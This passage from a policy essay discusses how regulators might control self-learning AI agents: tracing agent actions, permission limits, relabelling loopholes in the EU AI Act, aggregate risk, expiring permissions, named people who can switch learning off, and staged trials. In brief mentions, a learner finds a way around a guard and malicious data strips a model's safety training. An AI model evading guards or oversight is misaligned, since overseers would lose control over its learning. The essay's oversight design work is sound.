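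Even if the attempts were a random sample, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as about 9% after 32 successes, and real attackers would look for methods that the sample missed. The result also depends on the agent's actions being simple enough to trace. No program can determine the effects of every possible piece of code, so operators would have to restrict the agent to a set of structured actions. Qin and colleagues built both the tracer and the software they use as their main example. They know of no test that follows one agent through its whole working life.

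They also tested whether an operator could teach an agent its limits. Small open models became more cautious in general but learned little of the operator's specific rule. Teaching the rule made no difference to two frontier models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, because both already made reasonable choices in the test. In another test, the two models gave identical answers to all 24 questions, so it couldn't have revealed that a supplier had replaced one with the other. A company that repeats the same questions after each update could likewise miss a change.

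Ferreira (2026) proposes limiting what an agent may learn about its user. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a purely theoretical paper, he or she argues that an always-present assistant should personalise its help only within bounds its user has authorised, under a mandate the user can revoke. The experiments with harmless tasks suggest that limits on subject matter won't be enough. Goemans and colleagues add in *Position* that a model could lose its safety training by accident, or because malicious users feed it bad data. Limits on what a system can change about itself are more promising because, for example, an insulin pump that can change only a few numbers can't acquire a new attitude to its user, whatever data it receives.

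Permission limits have the best direct evidence, although it comes from a small test. They can also enforce some task limits, since an agent that can't open applicants' files can't search them. A manager could still paste a CV into a conversation with the agent, so the company needs a rule for its staff as well.

Freezing a general-purpose agent may also sacrifice more performance than freezing a narrow system. Qin and colleagues cite NVIDIA's ASPIRE, a robotics system that writes new skills from its own experience and keeps those that pass tests. Its success rate on unfamiliar long tasks rose from 4% to 31% without human help. But engineers could collect such skills, test them together and release them once a month. Anyone considering automatic learning because of this gain should first find out how much of it monthly releases would preserve.

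### Relabelling, small harms and outdated rules

A maker could try to escape an exclusion by renaming the task. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine this problem in the EU's AI Act. Under the Act, whether a system is high-risk often depends on the use its provider intends, but a general-purpose agent may have no single intended use.

Draft guidelines from the European Commission, published in May 2026, close part of the gap. A provider of a general-purpose system has to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone doesn't count if those documents show that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A company that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the provider's legal duties. The original provider then has to help with compliance, unless it clearly said that nobody should adapt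 the system in this way. That exception gives every provider a reason to include such a statement.

Rules are harder to evade if they describe effects. A rule for "any system that determines how much of a drug a patient receives" covers a dosing system even if its maker sells it as a wellness coach. A law that relied on product labels would fail for much the same reason as the checking program that looked only at the names of actions.

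Small risks can also add up across systems that each meet the criteria. If a regulator permits 50 learning systems, and each has an independent 1% chance a year of causing a permanent harm, the chance of at least one such harm in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. The regulator should therefore limit the total risk for the whole hospital or sector and divide that limit among the systems. If several systems use the same underlying model, one fault could affect them all at once, so the regulator should also assess them together.

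The four steps don't refer to any particular technology, but the judgements people make with them will go out of date as methods change. Better guards or faster tests could make an exclusion unnecessary. A more capable learner could make a permission unsafe by finding a way around a guard that stopped an earlier one. Exclusions and permissions should both expire after a fixed time, perhaps three years, and a permission should end sooner if the maker replaces the underlying model.

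### Who decides, and how to lift an exclusion

Regulators that already approve medical devices, machines and aircraft could apply the steps in their own fields. The maker would supply the evidence, and an independent assessor would check it. People who would suffer the harm, such as patients, should also have a say in how much of it is tolerable. Decisions about weapons belong to states, which could lift a treaty ban only by changing the treaty.

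Many office agents have no specialist regulator, so the organisation that uses the agent has to judge the task itself. It should also name a person who can switch learning off. That person might not work for the company that runs the agent. Ferreira distinguishes the power to end an agent's authority to act from the power to shut it down. A hospital that uses an assistant on a supplier's servers may have only the first power, so its contract should require the supplier to stop the learning on request.

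Human approval can become a formality. Somebody who receives 200 requests to widen an agent's permissions in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. Qin and colleagues suggest a lighter procedure for routine changes within limits that people approved earlier, which would leave reviewers more time for unusual changes.

To lift an exclusion, a maker would have to overcome the reason for it:

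- If retraining did nearly as well, the maker needs a controlled comparison in which the learner does clearly better with the same inputs.
- If nothing excluded a permanent harm, the maker needs a new guard and an independent test of the assumptions behind it.
- If mistakes affected too many cases before anyone could correct them, the maker needs faster evidence, a delay before actions take effect, or fewer users.

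The regulator could then allow learning in stages, starting with a silent trial and moving on to a small live one.

The size of the live trial should depend on the worst plausible fault. If a fault could seriously harm at most 1 in 500 patients, and the regulator will accept no more than one expected case, the trial can include up to 500 patients until their outcomes are known. The trial shouldn't begin without good evidence for the 1 in 500 figure. If the system exceeds its permitted rate of harm at any stage, learning should switch off automatically and stay off until the maker has explained the failure and the regulator has approved a new trial.
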